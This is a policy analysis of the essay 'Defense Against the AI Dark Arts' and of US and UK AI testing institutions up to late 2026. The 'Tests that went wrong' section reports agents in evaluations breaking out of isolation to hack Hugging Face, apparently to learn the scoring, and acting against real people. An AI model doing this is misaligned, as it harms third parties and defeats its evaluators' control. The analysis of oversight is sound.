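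Money is a further limit. Under the section the authors chose, Congress must ordinarily approve spending once the total for an industrial shortfall passes $50 million, which is less than the estimated cost of training GPT-4. A president could use the section to support a partnership, but could not build one "on a historic scale" with it alone.

The authors overlooked a part of the Act that may suit them better, which lets competing firms work together on defense problems through voluntary agreements. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, reported that Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, wanted to use such agreements to let companies "essentially collude" on supply chain problems. AI companies could perhaps share threat information in the same way. The provision is also one of the few that never expire, according to the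 Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

Most of the Act remains in force only through short extensions. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then renewed it until September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiration date to December 11, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap had become law. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that Congress had no new spending deal with less than two weeks left, though lawmakers expected another stopgap.

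A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the Title I powers to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. If it passed, a president could no longer use Title I for AI defense just by judging it necessary, and would first need an emergency or disaster declaration.

### Judging a company the government needs

Under the authors' plan, governments would depend on frontier companies for defense and want investors to keep funding them, while the institutes would judge whether those companies' products were too dangerous. The authors expect lawsuits to follow a finding of catastrophic risk, which makes this conflict worse. An institute that published such a finding might bankrupt a supplier its government relied on, and there might be few replacements because the authors think the industry may be a "natural oligopoly."

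"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" includes safeguards for the partnership. Governments would hire enough experts to avoid being "helplessly dependent" on private firms. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research would help the institutes check the companies' tests. Regulators would remain separate, and elected leaders would make the final decisions.

These measures would make the evaluators more competent, but they do less to protect them from pressure. Under the plan, officials who buy from a company could still control the evaluators' budget or delay their reports. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" lists as an advantage that governments providing capital would gain a say in how companies are run. Their investment would also give those governments a financial reason to avoid bad news. As long as testing is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can refuse the next test.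 The essay mentions the president's broad power to demand information under the Defense Production Act but doesn't connect it to the institutes.

Recent use of the Act adds a political risk. In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries in the name of defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) covered a recent example, support for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. If a president chose AI partners this way, the institutes would have to evaluate companies the president favored. A government can also turn against a supplier, as the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed.

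Within the coalition, British evaluators could review American judgments of American companies, since Britain has less to gain from those companies' profits. This would be only a partial remedy, because Britain would need the same few companies for its own defense. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" calls for the two institutes to work together but does not propose that they check each other.

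## Reception and government action, 2025 to December 2026

The essay appears to have attracted little published response and no extended review or critique. The Hoover Institution promoted it with an announcement and the interview with Zelikow, and Carnegie listed the work by Zelikow and colleagues on its website with a line about securing "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Over the next two years governments adopted several measures that resemble the essay's proposals, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because President Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already taken a similar approach and a series of AI incidents in 2026 gave officials other reasons to act.

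Zelikow had told the Hoover Institution that he understood why the new Trump administration might want to cut back regulation, and that it did not share some of the Biden administration's concerns. He asked the new administration to "brush past some of those irritants" and keep the testing skills that the American institute was building with Britain. The administration kept the institute but renamed it twice and gave an intelligence agency the lead role in secret testing.

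In March 2025, Schmidt co-wrote a tougher plan, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. The paper proposed a form of deterrence that it called "mutual assured AI malfunction." A state that raced for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centers. The paper also proposed tracking AI chips and protecting model weights to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

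The Hoover essay relies on defense instead, with allies studying what an enemy might build and preparing for it. Both plans need good intelligence about rivals' AI, so Schmidt had not given up on threat assessment. But the plans could conflict, because Beijing might see a secret allied laboratory that trained models to do terrible harm as the kind of bid for dominance that provokes sabotage.

### The civilian institute after 2024

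The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI," for "Super Intelligence," which Hendrix (2026) described in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

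The center is still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its mission statement, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers part of the essay's agenda. Staff evaluate the capabilities of adversaries' systems and look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior in them. The center leads only "unclassified evaluations" of national security risks. Biden's memorandum had likewise left classified testing to other agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy. The center must also ensure American "dominance" of international standards, which is an awkward goal for a member of a coalition.

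The center receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and NIST's director has run the center since. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

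The center's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted in the ABC News article feared that political appointees or industry could influence the findings, while others thought the move might bring the center more prominence and money. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" called for independent judgment from evaluators, which is harder for a center that has no permanent head and has been asked to report to the president's staff.

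The same article says the center stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer issued reports on particular AI systems. But in November the center asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Such guidance helps evaluators design tests, but it doesn't show the public how a given model performed.

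Testing seems to have expanded. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before and after release. The agreements don't show how thoroughly the center examines those models.

### Executive Order 14409 and the NSA

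The largest step toward the government capacity that the authors wanted came in June 2026, when Trump issued Executive Order 14409. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, described the process it created:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for measuring advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA, which makes and breaks codes and gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models meet the classified threshold. These become "covered frontier models."
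3. Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. They then release the model to "trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before wider release.

Early access for trusted partners is a countermeasure in the essay's sense, because it gives defenders time to fix their systems before attackers have the same tool. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the small civilian center would be mainly responsible for dealing with a model that could tutor someone in making biological weapons, which is the essay's example.

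The program also covers different models from the ones that worried the authors most. They wanted independent evaluation before anyone published a frontier model's weights. The voluntary framework covers models whose developers keep their code private, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), a page from the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

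The White House says it finished the framework on August 1, but it has not published the text. That month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

Some evidence suggests that the program is operating. In a lawsuit over the framework, the government listed 28 records, mostly emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before release. The records run from June 25 to September 17, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), in which Bot Mutiny, a little-known website, describes an index that Protect Democracy posted. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in Axios, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the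 administration "has rejected or pulled back several." He did not name the models or his sources for this. If he is right, the program is less voluntary in practice than its legal basis suggests.

VandeHei also described an episode that resembles the essay's sequence from threat assessment to countermeasures. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the civilian center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it, but it is unclear whether all of them paused. After months of private talks, the NSA issued a public warning and guidance on moving to safer encryption. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the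 encryption that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat.

In his Hoover Institution interview, Zelikow had named cryptography as a field where the dangers could be "game changing." In this case the government had time to prepare, but it learned of the danger from the companies. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" had expressed doubt that companies would study such threats, but here the companies found an important one through their own research and chose to report it. The government would have no such warning about similar work in a Chinese laboratory.

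In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump also asked his science advisers for a report on risks. These steps put AI threats higher on the president's agenda, but neither shows that the government can yet assess a hostile model.

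Together, the order and the task force gave the security agencies a larger role than "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" proposed when it accepted a civilian lead. VandeHei writes that only the NSA has the expertise and staff to test the best models for dangers. That is plausible, but the civilian center's limited budget is part of the reason. The essay had warned in 2024 that the institutes lacked the resources for their mission, and the government responded by relying on an agency that already had them.

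### What governments learned about Chinese models

Public work on foreign AI has concentrated on models that anyone can use. NIST reported that the civilian center evaluated V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in April 2026. The center later assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from China's Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute found that both models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Countermeasures against a new American capability may therefore have less than half a year to work before attackers can download something similar.

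These evaluations do part of what the authors asked for. They measure how strong a rival's published models are, but not what a hostile government could do with a model it trained in secret on its own data. Any official work on that question is presumably classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government has filled the gap that most concerned the authors.

The dispute over distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, bears on how different hostile models are likely to be. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, September 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people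 familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, November 2026).

If Chinese developers do depend heavily on American models, their products will probably share many of those models' abilities, and tests of American products would reveal more about the Chinese threat than the essay assumed. The accusation does not cover models that a military might build for a special purpose. Johnson (2026), in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a proposal by some members of Congress to have NIST help developers resist such copying.

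### The partnership with Britain

The American and British institutes still test models together. In July 2026 they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The British AI Security Institute said the assessment showed that the model trailed the leading American models. The two governments could study Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they could not control whether Moonshot published them.

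The partnership came under strain within weeks. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cited an October report in the *Telegraph* that the administration had since dropped the request.

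The British institute has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) noted in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, although its tests before release had already found dozens of vulnerabilities. A single request from Washington could therefore cut off Britain's access to American companies' products. British evaluators cannot serve as a check on American judgments under those conditions, and the essay's inner circle would need an access agreement that holds even if White House policy changes.

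In October Britain renewed a partnership with Canada to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, which the Cabinet Office announced in *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The wider network of national institutes met in Seoul in July to discuss good practice in testing. Both arrangements resemble the outer circles of cooperation the authors proposed more than the small coalition they wanted for secret work on hostile AI. No government has announced such a coalition.

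### Tests that went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. The break-in strengthens the case for taking seriously the loss-of-control threat described in the essay, although the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

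A British failure bears more directly on the plan to have governments study dangerous capabilities themselves. During a cyber evaluation, the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and organizations. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and it could resume most work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

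The essay compared such work to research on dangerous germs in secure laboratories, and in this case a leading government evaluator had failed to contain what it was testing. More realistic tests also tend to be riskier, because agents need access to realistic tools. The authors were right to want regulation of the evaluation work itself, but they focused mostly on preventing theft, and evaluators also have to contain the agents they test.

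American civilian and intelligence officials have begun to address this together. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA, the federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for developers and evaluators whose agents exceed their instructions, from monitoring and shutdown to notifying the government. The document is the clearest public example of the cooperation Zelikow and his coauthors wanted between the civilian institute and the security agencies. It does not show whether companies follow the advice.

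### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

"Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" expressed hope that governments and frontier companies would settle the terms of their partnership without much coercion, but the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic became coercive. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

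Two courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

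The essay set aside military uses of AI, and its ten issues for the partnership did not include a company's right to refuse some of those uses. The dispute suggests that military uses are hard to separate from the study of threats. A company that helps the government study threats could also supply it with weapons, and officials can punish the company in one role for what it does in the other. The NSA, which reviews unreleased models, is part of the Defense Department. Anthropic nevertheless kept reporting its findings about encryption to the NSA, so the dispute did not end cooperation on threats.

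### Secret testing and public accountability

Protect Democracy sued in September 2026 to obtain the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participants. It called the program a "secret de facto regulatory regime," according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government quickly produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly." On October 30 the government withheld all 30 remaining records, despite an agreement the two sides had made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

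There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. Zelikow argued for "extremely sensitive, secret, carefully guarded research" so that the government could react before an enemy struck. An attacker could learn from a published cyber benchmark which abilities matter most, and developers could train their models to stay just below a published threshold. Publishing the encryption findings in detail before anyone had a defense would have been dangerous. The government also told Protect Democracy that the lists of trusted partners came from companies' confidential customer lists.

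Allen objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers may have them first, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. He points to the administration's record of favoring some companies and retaliating against others. Patrick Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that members of Congress had also attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc."

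The Federation of American Scientists objected more narrowly that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centers with security clearances check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the security agencies would keep the final decision. The extra review would take time and money, but it would let qualified outsiders check the work without making the tests public.

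The withheld records suggest that the government has stretched the argument for secrecy too far. It cited national security to withhold the seven-page framework and the lists of partners. But according to Bot Mutiny, it relied only on an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice to withhold a draft executive order from May, the record it identified as covering the program's legal authority. Publishing a statement of that authority, or of any right companies have to appeal decisions, would not help anyone build a weapon. "Defense Against the AI Dark Arts" called for elected leaders to decide which AI risks were worth taking, and voters cannot judge those decisions without knowing the rules under which officials make them.
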